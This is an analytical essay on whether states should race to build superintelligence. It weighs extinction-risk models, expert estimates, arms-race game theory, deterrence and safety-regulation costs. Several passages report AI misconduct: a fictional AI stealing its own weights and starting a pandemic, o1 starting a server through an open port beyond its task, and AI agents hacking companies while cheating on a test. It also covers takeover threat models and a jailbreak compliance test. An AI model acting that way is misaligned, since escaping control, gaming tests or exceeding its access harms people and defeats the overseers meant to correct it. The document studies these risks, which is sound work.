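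The example makes a generous assumption about how much racing helps. If coordinating already gave the preferred builder a 70 percent chance of leading, the break-even risk at *r* = 0.5 would fall to 10 percent. Racing would also gain little if the rival could steal the results. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks current security makes such theft a serious danger (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they fix their security.

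The model also leaves out shared control. If coordination led to an arrangement worth 0.9 in which neither side dominated, racing at *r* = 0.5 would break even at 5 percent, and no added risk would be worth taking. The model treats the rival's behavior as fixed too, whereas *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states that respond to each other. Someone who picks the inputs can get almost any answer. In a discussion of *China won't win the AI race*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter granted that suitable numbers could justify racing if coordination were impossible, but called the argument "sloppy" and complained that it lacked the regret such a conclusion deserves.

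### When the builder affects the risk

So far *p* has depended only on the policy, but one developer may be more careful than another. Let *a* be the chance of extinction if the preferred builder finishes first and *b* the chance if the rival does, and let *q* now be the chance that the preferred builder finishes first. The expected value becomes

*q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)*r*.

The winner's identity can now matter even to someone who cares only about survival. Suppose that if the preferred side holds back, *q* is 0.5, *a* is 5 percent and *b* is 30 percent. The total risk of extinction is 17.5 percent. Racing doubles *a* to 10 percent because the preferred builder takes less care, but it also raises *q* to 0.8. The total falls to 14 percent, because shifting the odds toward the safer builder lowers the risk by 7.5 points and the extra haste adds back four.

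The claim that a careful winner is the best protection rests on this arithmetic, but the result is easily reversed. If the race also made the rival more reckless, raising *b* from 30 to 50 percent, the total would rise to 18 percent, which is worse than holding back. The argument holds only if one builder is much safer than the other and racing doesn't make either of them much more dangerous.

### If every builder would fail

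Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the limiting case, in which *a* and *b* are both close to 1. Every term in the sum is then close to zero, so neither *q* nor *r* can make much difference. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* draws this conclusion when it rejects the hope that the "right" people will build superintelligence first, on the grounds that superintelligence is "a global suicide bomb".

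Their argument, as explained in AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), begins with how developers make AI. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers until the system gives good answers, and nobody can look at those numbers and predict what the system will do in new circumstances. The process rewards behavior and shapes motives only indirectly. Evolution favored people who sought energy-rich food, and so gave them a taste for sugar. Once people had enough control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which satisfies that taste without providing energy. Similarly, an AI trained to win people's approval might find, once powerful enough, that drugging them worked best.

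Training for success also tends to produce persistence. In a hacking test of OpenAI's o1, the programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers. The model found an open port, started the server itself and finished the task. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to pursue its own strange goals with the same persistence, and they think very few of the goals it could acquire would allow people to survive. In a conflict, a superintelligence could copy itself and think far faster than its opponents.

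The book's critics mostly accept that this could happen but doubt that it is nearly certain. Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas AI developers can pause training, test the system and change course. They can also use today's AI to study how to align the next generation. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell its good solutions from its bad ones. This is a serious difficulty, but it doesn't rule out a system useful enough to help but too weak to take over.

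A misaligned system might also fail. In the book's story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually destroys humanity. Kraus notes that each step depends on lapses people could correct, such as poor security at the AI company and in biology laboratories. Cheap AI monitors could watch the more capable systems, and other AI agents might resist one system's bid for power, unless they joined it.

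How suddenly the danger arrives may matter most. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* objects that Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, becomes dangerous through an invented technique that makes it abruptly smarter, and that the story depends mostly on this technique. If capabilities grew gradually, developers could catch misaligned systems while they were still weak. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that there must eventually be a first system able to kill everyone, and that methods tested only on weaker systems may fail on it. But those tests would reveal more about that system if it differed only slightly from its predecessors.

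Kraus finds it implausible that Sable finishes its training in a world that has barely noticed the danger. By September 2026, people in the real world were publicly voicing alarm. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) describes how AI agents hacked several companies while trying to cheat on a test, and Amodei cited the attack when he called for a slower pace. The episode supports Kraus's expectation that people will react to warnings. It also gives Yudkowsky and Soares an example of AI systems pursuing a goal by means their developers did not want.

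### The remaining 5 percent

Supporters of racing reply that a country might as well try to win even if alignment will probably fail. If the risk of extinction is 95 percent, they argue, everyone dies in those cases no matter who builds the AI, but in the other 5 percent humanity survives and the winner may control the world.

This works if nothing can change the 95 percent risk. The chance of survival is then the same under both policies and cancels out, so racing is better whenever *r* is below 1. With *r* at 0.5 and the original values of *q*, racing is worth 0.045 and coordinating 0.0375. But when the chance of survival is only 5 percent, reducing the risk by one percentage point raises that chance by a fifth. Coordinating would overtake racing if it brought the risk just below 94 percent, or below 86 percent if *r* were −0.5. MIRI's research leaders don't regard the risk as fixed, since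 their estimate that the chance of extinction is "upward of 90%" assumes no aggressive policy response.

A rival determined to build regardless makes the problem harder. If one country stayed out and the rival went ahead at 95 percent risk, the expected value would be 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025, which is lower than the 0.045 from racing. In a model described by the University of Chicago Harris School, companies similarly race despite a negative expected value, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

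But a government can also try to stop the rival. Suppose an agreement would restore the 0.7125 from the first example, while a failed attempt would leave the rival to build alone. The attempt would then need only about a 3 percent chance of success to beat racing. If the agreement could reduce the risk only to 50 percent, the attempt would need about a 6 percent chance. So when the risk is very high, the rejoinder justifies racing only if one thinks the danger is almost impossible to reduce.

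### What people estimate the risk to be

Hubinger's September estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade is a personal judgment. In the post, which Smith reproduces, Hubinger explains that there is not yet a plan for aligning superintelligence and that Anthropic is "not clearly on track" to have one. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger considers the risk from current systems low.

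Christiano's warnings two months later cover a much shorter period. Speaking as a private citizen, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the chance of an AI takeover within the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. In the same interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he estimated perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, his two full-speed estimates imply a more than 30 percent chance that superintelligence would lead to takeover. As evidence that AI is advancing quickly, Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

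An AI takeover would not necessarily cause human extinction. In the lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and being in control, with people as powerless to stop them as a private citizen facing the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but not certain that everyone would. The difference between takeover and extinction is large for someone whose priority is strictly survival, but it may be small in the model, because neither government would lead in either case.

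Panels of forecasters give lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts in May and June about the chance that, by 2100, AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. The main reason forecasters gave for the difference was that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

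These are among the few estimates that bear on how speed changes *p*. With 2 percent for coordinating and 10 percent for racing, the simple model would favor racing if *r* were below about 0.74. But that overstates the risk by treating every such catastrophe as extinction. It also assumes that racing would account for the whole difference between slow and rapid progress. If racing changed the pace only a little, it would add less risk, though it might also do less to secure the lead.

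Concern about extinction was common among researchers well before 2026. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of them in 2023, and the median researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. The mean was between 15 and 20 percent because some gave much higher answers. The same year, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20 percent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

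In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median of 3 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate, so their records since the tournament don't settle which group was right about extinction. Skill at predicting the next three years may also be weak evidence of skill at predicting an event that has never happened.

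Some of these disagreements are only apparent, because the estimates cover different events and periods. Others come from different expectations about when AI will become powerful. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AI to beat top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations around 2050, assuming it happens this century. Anyone who expects that will give a low estimate for the next year or decade. The panel also answered before the run of mathematical results that impressed Christiano.

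Selection also matters, because people worried about AI are more likely to work on its safety and perhaps to answer surveys about it. Most people also find small probabilities hard to judge. When researchers asked the public how likely extinction was, the median answer was 5 percent with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another.

A government needs two risk estimates, one for racing and one for the best alternative. Hubinger gives only a total. Christiano says that going at full speed would be significantly more dangerous, but doesn't estimate the difference.

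### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Bostrom calculated in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth as much as saving 100 million lives. Many people suspect a mistake in calculations where a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything that is likely to happen.

The simple model avoids part of this problem because it only compares futures with one another, so multiplying the value of every future by a trillion would leave the break-even risk unchanged. But vast stakes can still affect the result through *r*. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the rival's rule would be 100 times as bad as the preferred future is good. That possibility lowers *r* from 0.5 to about −0.5 and raises the acceptable extinction risk from 21 to 66 percent. A contributor to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, another LessWrong discussion, notes that the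 value of victory could dominate the calculation in the same way if winning meant using all reachable resources for the winner's values. Anyone who distrusts arguments for survival that rely on tiny probabilities should be equally wary of these.

One remedy is to ignore any probability below some cutoff, but small risks can add up to large ones. If a developer made 1,000 decisions that each added a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction, a cutoff applied to each decision might permit them all, even though together they would create a risk of nearly 10 percent.

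Many current estimates of extinction risk are far from tiny. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and puts the risk below 25 percent, argues that it is hard to construct a reasonable forecast with less than a 5 to 10 percent chance of the worst outcome within a decade. He admits that people usually ignore speculative disasters with that probability, and often benefit from doing so. Fear of overpopulation, for example, led governments to sterilize millions of people by force, and the predicted disaster never came. But the habit of ignoring such disasters also led commentators to dismiss Covid while it was still confined to China. Even a 1 percent risk of killing everyone is high enough to matter in ordinary safety policy. The objection about tiny probabilities is stronger against a claim that one minor regulation would reduce extinction risk by a millionth, because nobody could tell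 whether the regulation would lower the risk, raise it or have no effect.

### Whether anyone may take the gamble

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The objection is that no government or company may risk everyone's life on its own judgment, however favorable the odds. Expected value doesn't account for this objection because it treats a risk that people accept the same as a risk that someone forces on them.

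Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, points out that Bostrom still believes building superintelligence too early could cause extinction, but now thinks the gains could outweigh even a fairly large risk.

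But a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and most of the people whose lives are at stake here have not given theirs. The argument also supports speed more than a particular winner, since a rival's cure could save just as many lives if the rival shared it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and defers the question of what timing would minimize existential risk.

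A complete ban on risking everyone's lives would be difficult to obey. In the first example, coordinating also carries a 5 percent risk, so the ban would forbid both policies. Someone could reply that causing a risk is worse than failing to prevent one. That distinction helps defend a country that stays out of the race, but it is less clear for one that negotiates a slower race and then joins it.

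A more workable rule would cap the risk that a government may add without the world's agreement, much as the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set a threshold for the risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. If the cap were one percentage point, a government could race at a total risk of 6 percent but not at 20 percent, even though racing has the higher expected value at 20 percent when *r* is 0.5. Who wins would still matter a lot under the cap, since at 6 percent racing would have the higher expected value unless *r* were above about 0.97. But the government would first have to show that racing added no more than one point, and current estimates are too rough to establish that.

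## Strategic arguments for leading the race and against running it

How much racing raises the risk of extinction depends on what rivals do, whether the leading country can control what it builds, and what a lead is worth. The argument for racing covers all three, and many who make it take the danger of extinction seriously. They want the lead partly because they think only a leader can take time for safety without falling behind.

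### The case for leading

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the argument for leading the race its best-known form in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. The argument rests on four premises: that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive strategic advantage; that China will compete for it and no treaty will restrain China; that the leading country can keep control of its own AI; and that a country well ahead can use part of its lead to work on safety.

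Aschenbrenner hopes the contest will end in a bargain. Once the United States had clearly won, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on dangerous uses, because it would know it could no longer win.

Dario Amodei published a similar plan that October in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly and keep adversaries from getting the same hardware. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to any country that supported it, and its opponents would eventually do better by accepting the offer than by competing. Amodei thought this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the position they held when the Soviet Union fell. Max Tegmark, a physicist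 at MIT, quotes the plan at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) to attack it.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper released in May, describes two possible futures. In one, Washington stops chip smuggling and prevents Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. American AI is then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the other, Washington does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic warns that such a close race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when America has a large lead.

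The company expects a contest with no finish line, in which either democracies or authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI. This is easier to believe than Aschenbrenner's claim that the winner will dominate everyone, but it also means less is at stake, because a country that falls behind can catch up. A double-digit risk of extinction is hard to justify for the sake of staying ahead in such a contest.

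### Whether a lead would be decisive

Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, and expects superintelligence to produce a century of such progress in less than a decade.

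If superintelligence produced ten years of ordinary progress each year, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's advantage over Iraq. The American lead in late 2026 is nine months at most, which would be worth seven or eight years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner adds that even a few months could be decisive during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly build better ones. The conversion assumes that armies could buy, build and learn to use new weapons as fast as AI could design them. A country with designs for a new missile defense would still have to manufacture the interceptors, though Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to make that much faster.

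Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's co-authors, had earlier questioned the whole premise in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They suggest thinking of AI progress as a ladder of capability levels. Advocates of racing seem to imagine that whoever reaches a particular level gains power over everyone below, including a rival just one level down. But the advantage may depend on the size of the gap. An AI at level 30 might dominate a world of level-15 systems but not a rival at level 29.

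Large leads are also hard to keep. A follower can train on the leader's outputs or steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. They doubt that a few months' work could raise it to four or five. Aschenbrenner agrees that security is terrible and treats this as a reason to lock down the laboratories.

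An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a large one before anyone had time to steal or copy the result. This is the best answer to the ladder argument, but it weakens another part of the case for racing. The faster AI systems improve one another, the less time people have to check them, so the leader is most likely to lose control under the same conditions that would make a small lead decisive.

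### Nuclear weapons

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991 but China has hundreds, so Aschenbrenner has to argue that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. In his account, better sensors would find its submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage its weapons, and thousands of interceptors would meet each missile it managed to fire.

In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, James Fearon argues that a reliable disarming strike and a perfect defense are both unlikely. The defender can use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. The attacker can never rehearse the whole operation against the real target. Even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military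 advantage therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

Disarming a nuclear power is difficult because a single surviving missile submarine could destroy many cities. Suppose the defender has ten of these submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one before it fires. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 60 percent. A superintelligence might raise the chance for each submarine to 99.9 percent, which would make the overall chance 99 percent. The attacking government would still have to risk its cities on an estimate that nobody could have tested.

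Rendall and colleagues think Fearon is too quick to discount superintelligence because people cannot yet say what it would be like. They point out that viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, but biological warfare became a real danger. They compare people speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their argument is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would survive, but it is no reason to expect a first strike to work. It applies equally to confident plans for winning with superintelligence, since those also assume that people can predict what it would do.

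If Fearon is right, losing the race would not mean permanent subjection, because a country that kept its nuclear weapons could refuse the winner's orders. Fearon worries more that AI could help small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons, or run campaigns that turn a society against itself, dangers that would remain even if China lost the race.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do. A government that thought its rival was about to neutralize its deterrent might attack first, even if the rival could never have done it. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side might enter a crisis believing that it was stronger. One side might not know that the other had already broken into its systems. Because many of the world's advanced chips come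 from Taiwan, an AI race would also raise the stakes in a place where the two countries might fight anyway.

They also question whether states would start a preventive war. Politicians may regard superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to attack, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China risking nuclear war over a data center that appeared harmless. Signs of an intelligence explosion could make them more willing to take that risk. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to prevent a smaller shift in the balance of power than an intelligence explosion could bring.

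Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that a faster and more open race might be safer. She thinks countries are most likely to miscalculate during a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, and that reaching AGI sooner would shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed is the problem, because rivals cut corners to go faster. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which is hard to maintain when each side fears the other will steal its work.

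### Whether rivals would stop

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that feared superintelligence would also see that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind forever, so cheating would be too tempting. In his view, the nuclear treaties of the 1980s were stable because they left each superpower with thousands of warheads, and a cheater who built a few hundred more gained almost nothing. He thinks an AI treaty would be unstable in the same way as a ban on all nuclear weapons, under which the first country to build a handful could threaten everyone else.

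This objection works only if a short lead is decisive. If a country needs to be several years ahead before it can dominate others, one that cheats on a treaty for six months gains little, and the other side has time to respond. Anyone persuaded by the ladder argument should therefore be more hopeful about treaties.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game between two countries, each of which can race or hold back. They start with the payoffs an advocate of racing might assign, then revise them in three steps. The numbers below are one country's payoffs, and the game is the same for its rival.

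| Outcome | Advocate's view | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting that a lead is decisive | After adding the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the advocate's version, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the final version, each country does best by matching its rival, whether the rival races or holds back. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone.

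Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion depends mostly on their last step, which concerns how much the countries would gain by cooperating. Before that step, even with the risks and doubts about the prize included, a country never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether it races or not, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. In the final version, a country does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in three. They say that only the order of the payoffs matters, so nobody should take that threshold literally. But it shows that a government can have reason to hold back without being sure its rival will, and that a government convinced its rival will race should race too, unless it can change the rival's mind.

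Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI had started, because governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many of the best models were free to download. A country that starts racing may create the race it feared by convincing its rival that restraint is hopeless.

Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of a race: war, loss of control, and victory by the rival. Aschenbrenner's own essay gives a reason to worry about the third. Over a decade, China built about as much new electrical capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity hardly changed. If power plants become the main limit on AI, provoking China into an all-out effort could make it harder for the United States to stay ahead.

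Anthropic rates China's ability to compete lower. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, and another that tighter export controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry. These figures support export controls, but they also weaken the argument for hurrying. If China cannot make much progress without American chips, the United States can slow down without losing its lead, as long as it keeps those chips out of China.

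One serious reply from defenders of racing is that restraint may hand the lead to someone less careful. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test using a common method for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and would benefit from the policies it recommends, though it did not run the test. The figures also measure protection against misuse, and a company could train its model to refuse every request for a bioweapon without knowing how to control a superintelligence.

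The other reply is that nobody could check whether a rival was keeping its promises. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the RAND collection that AI is unusually hard to control by treaty because its civilian and military uses are so often the same. Inspectors would have to look into both countries' economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems visibly different from civilian ones, for example by using distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets.

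An agreement limited to the most powerful systems would be easier to check than one covering all military AI. Training those systems still takes large clusters of chips, which, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, are relatively easy to monitor. But better algorithms will gradually let developers do the same work with less hardware. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also admit that few concrete proposals exist for punishing a country that cheats. Monitoring large data centers might therefore secure a few years of restraint, after which governments would need a better method.

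### Whether the leader would stay in control

Tegmark accepts that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful, but denies that its builders would get to use that power. He calls the race a "suicide race" because, he claims, developers are much closer to building AGI than to controlling it. They mostly train language models not to say harmful things, which is different from training them not to want harmful things. Tegmark compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his opinions. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other tools, and thought research on controlling such combinations had barely begun.

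Tegmark would require AGI developers to meet the kind of safety standard that other dangerous industries already meet. A jet engine's chance of failure must be below 0.0001 percent per hour, and a nuclear reactor's chance of a meltdown must be below 0.0001 percent per year. No AI company can offer a comparable figure for the chance of losing control of AGI. The lack of a figure does not prove that control would fail, and Tegmark's view that a solution will probably not arrive in time is an expert's judgment from 2024. But a country that races stakes its survival on control, and proponents of racing do not claim to have solved the problem. Aschenbrenner himself expects "extreme safety risks" during an intelligence explosion.

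As an alternative, Tegmark wants countries to develop "tool AI", by which he means AI that people can control and use for specific tasks, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. Each country would adopt safety standards in its own interest, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and nobody could build AGI without first showing that they could control it. The United States and China could later harmonize their rules and press other countries to follow.

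This plan needs less trust than a treaty, since a country that believed AGI would escape its control would have no reason to build it, whatever its rival did. But the definition of tool AI leaves regulators with the hardest problem, telling controllable systems from uncontrollable ones. Even a fully controllable research assistant could help someone build an uncontrollable AI. And companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars because they believe more general systems will be worth far more than the tools they already sell.

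A reader who commented on the essay thought the real disagreement was whether losing control is more likely than permanent authoritarian rule. These probabilities are connected, because a dictator can use AI to rule forever only if the AI obeys. Someone who sees an 80 percent chance that people will lose control of superintelligence, and a 50 percent chance of dictatorship if they keep it, will put the overall chance of dictatorship at 10 percent. Someone who sees only a 10 percent chance of losing control, but agrees about everything else, will put the chance of dictatorship at 45 percent. The two could share a low opinion of the Chinese government and still disagree about which danger to fear more.

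Obedient AI would also leave other dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, and alignment directly removes only one of them, a takeover by misaligned systems. A malicious owner could still misuse AI, a frightened rival could start a war, rapid change could break down one institution after another, and competition could lead people to gradually hand all control to AI. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could produce an American dictator. Aschenbrenner hopes that the tradition of the country's founders would prevent this, but if robot soldiers never mutiny, the risk of mutiny would no longer restrain a president any more than it would a foreign autocrat.

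### Whether a lead can be spent on safety

Aschenbrenner suggests that the leader might pause for six months during an intelligence explosion, or shift much of its computing power from building better systems to aligning the ones it has. He thinks a two-year lead would give it enough time for both, while a two-month lead would leave time for neither.

A six-month pause would use up most of the lead that the United States had in November 2026, unless the pause also slowed Chinese companies. The United States would have to guess how much of its lead remained, and the fear of losing to China that had persuaded it to race would also be a reason not to stop. A president who had spent years telling voters that every month mattered would find it hard to pause for half a year.

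A two-year American lead over China would also not give Anthropic, OpenAI or Google two years to spare, because companies make the decisions and these three compete closely with one another. Whichever moved slowest could lose its customers long before China caught up. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore needs either a single national project or a government willing to make American companies slow down together. By September 2026, Amodei had come to favor pacing.

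Rendall and colleagues doubt that the government would do this. The Trump administration has announced that it wants to dominate AI globally, and in their view it has shown little concern for alignment. They also ask how the promised bargain with China would come about. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States approached superintelligence, and then either accept American terms or let the United States disarm it with tolerable losses.

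Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why developers need to be able to stop, using a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, AI is safe as long as developers do not go beyond the capability level they know how to handle. Safety research raises that level, while ordinary AI research brings developers closer to it. Tests can warn them that they are about to cross it, but the warning is useless if competition prevents them from stopping. Racing also shortens the time researchers have with each generation of AI. If development goes twice as fast, a model that would have been the best available for a year is the best for only six months, so safety researchers have half as long to study and use it before a more dangerous one arrives.

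An advocate of racing can answer that the best way to learn to control powerful AI is to have it available to study, because findings from weaker systems may not apply. That is probably true of some research. But it supports building a more capable system and then pausing for a while to study it, which a company in a close race cannot do.

### What safety work costs

Opponents of AI safety laws often argue that the laws would help China. Scott Alexander tested this claim in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025). He starts from an American advantage of about ten to one in computing power, which he considers equal to a lead of one to two years. The main safety bills of the time would have required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

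Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, had budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed that a large company would pay $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that training a future model would cost. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the true cost closer to 1 percent. A second round of laws, which might require outside audits and chips that report their location, could add another 1 percent. The combined 2 percent would reduce the American advantage from 10 to about 9.8.

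If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, that reduction would shorten the United States' lead by three to six days. Alexander concedes that his estimate could be ten times too low, and that many such measures could add up. Ten measures that each raised training costs by 10 percent would make training about 2.6 times as expensive and use up five to ten months of the lead. That would be a serious loss, but the laws under discussion would have raised costs far less.

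Selling chips to China would have a much larger effect. Alexander cites projections that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China directly would reduce the ratio to about two. Some people who warned that safety laws would make the United States lose the race also supported those sales. Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has since allowed Nvidia to ship one powerful chip, the H200, to China under certain conditions.

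Safety rules might even lengthen the American lead over China. The security that stops a dangerous AI from escaping a data center also keeps out spies, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. American rules could strengthen the position of Chinese officials who want similar ones. A small law now might also prevent a panicked overreaction after an accident.

Alexander's estimate is a strong answer to the claim that America would lose its lead by adopting basic safety laws. But it covers only tests and paperwork, so it does not show that America could slow down further without losing much of that lead. The pause that Aschenbrenner imagines would take about six months, and if aligning superintelligence takes years of research, doing it properly could use up the whole lead. The laws that would cause little delay also do the least to prevent a loss of control of superintelligence.

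### Deterring everyone's bid for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) rejects a race. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They expect a race to encourage the thinking behind the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who thought that losing the race would be unbearable might accept a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control of the AI. They write that several powers taking this risk at once "amounts to global Russian roulette".

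*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that countries threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. It calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. A country that saw a rival making a bid for dominance would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers as a last resort. Because every country would expect this response, none would make such a bid. The plan does not require rivals to trust each other or care about extinction, because fear of domination gives each enough reason to stop the other.

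In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher makes the main criticism, that the threat to attack a rival's AI projects is hard to believe. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious point at which to attack, because AI improves in small steps, without a visible event like a missile launch. A government that waited for certainty might wait too long.

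Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that sabotage would not stop the gradual improvement of chips and algorithms, so deterrence could delay superintelligence but not prevent it. As data centers became better protected, covert sabotage might stop working, leaving only missile strikes. Both sides would also have to understand the threat in advance, because it would not deter a government that had not heard of it or did not believe it. Still, they think deterrence might be worth considering if a catastrophe or a rival's victory looked imminent, since it could buy time for an agreement.

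The plan also depends on what governments fear. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists as its first premise that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If Chinese leaders agree with Fearon that their nuclear weapons would still protect them, they have much less reason to attack an American data center and less reason to race.

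### Which premises each side needs

Aschenbrenner's case for racing needs all four of its premises. If a lead is not decisive, losing is bearable. If rivals would stop, racing is unnecessary. If the leader cannot keep control, winning is worthless, and if it cannot use its lead to improve safety, it has no better chance of surviving than anyone else. Someone who is 70 percent confident in each premise and considers them independent should be only about 24 percent confident that all four are true. An advocate who accepts extra extinction risk for the sake of victory can drop the last premise, but must then defend the winner-first view openly. Anthropic's version of the argument does not need a decisive advantage, so it justifies less risk.

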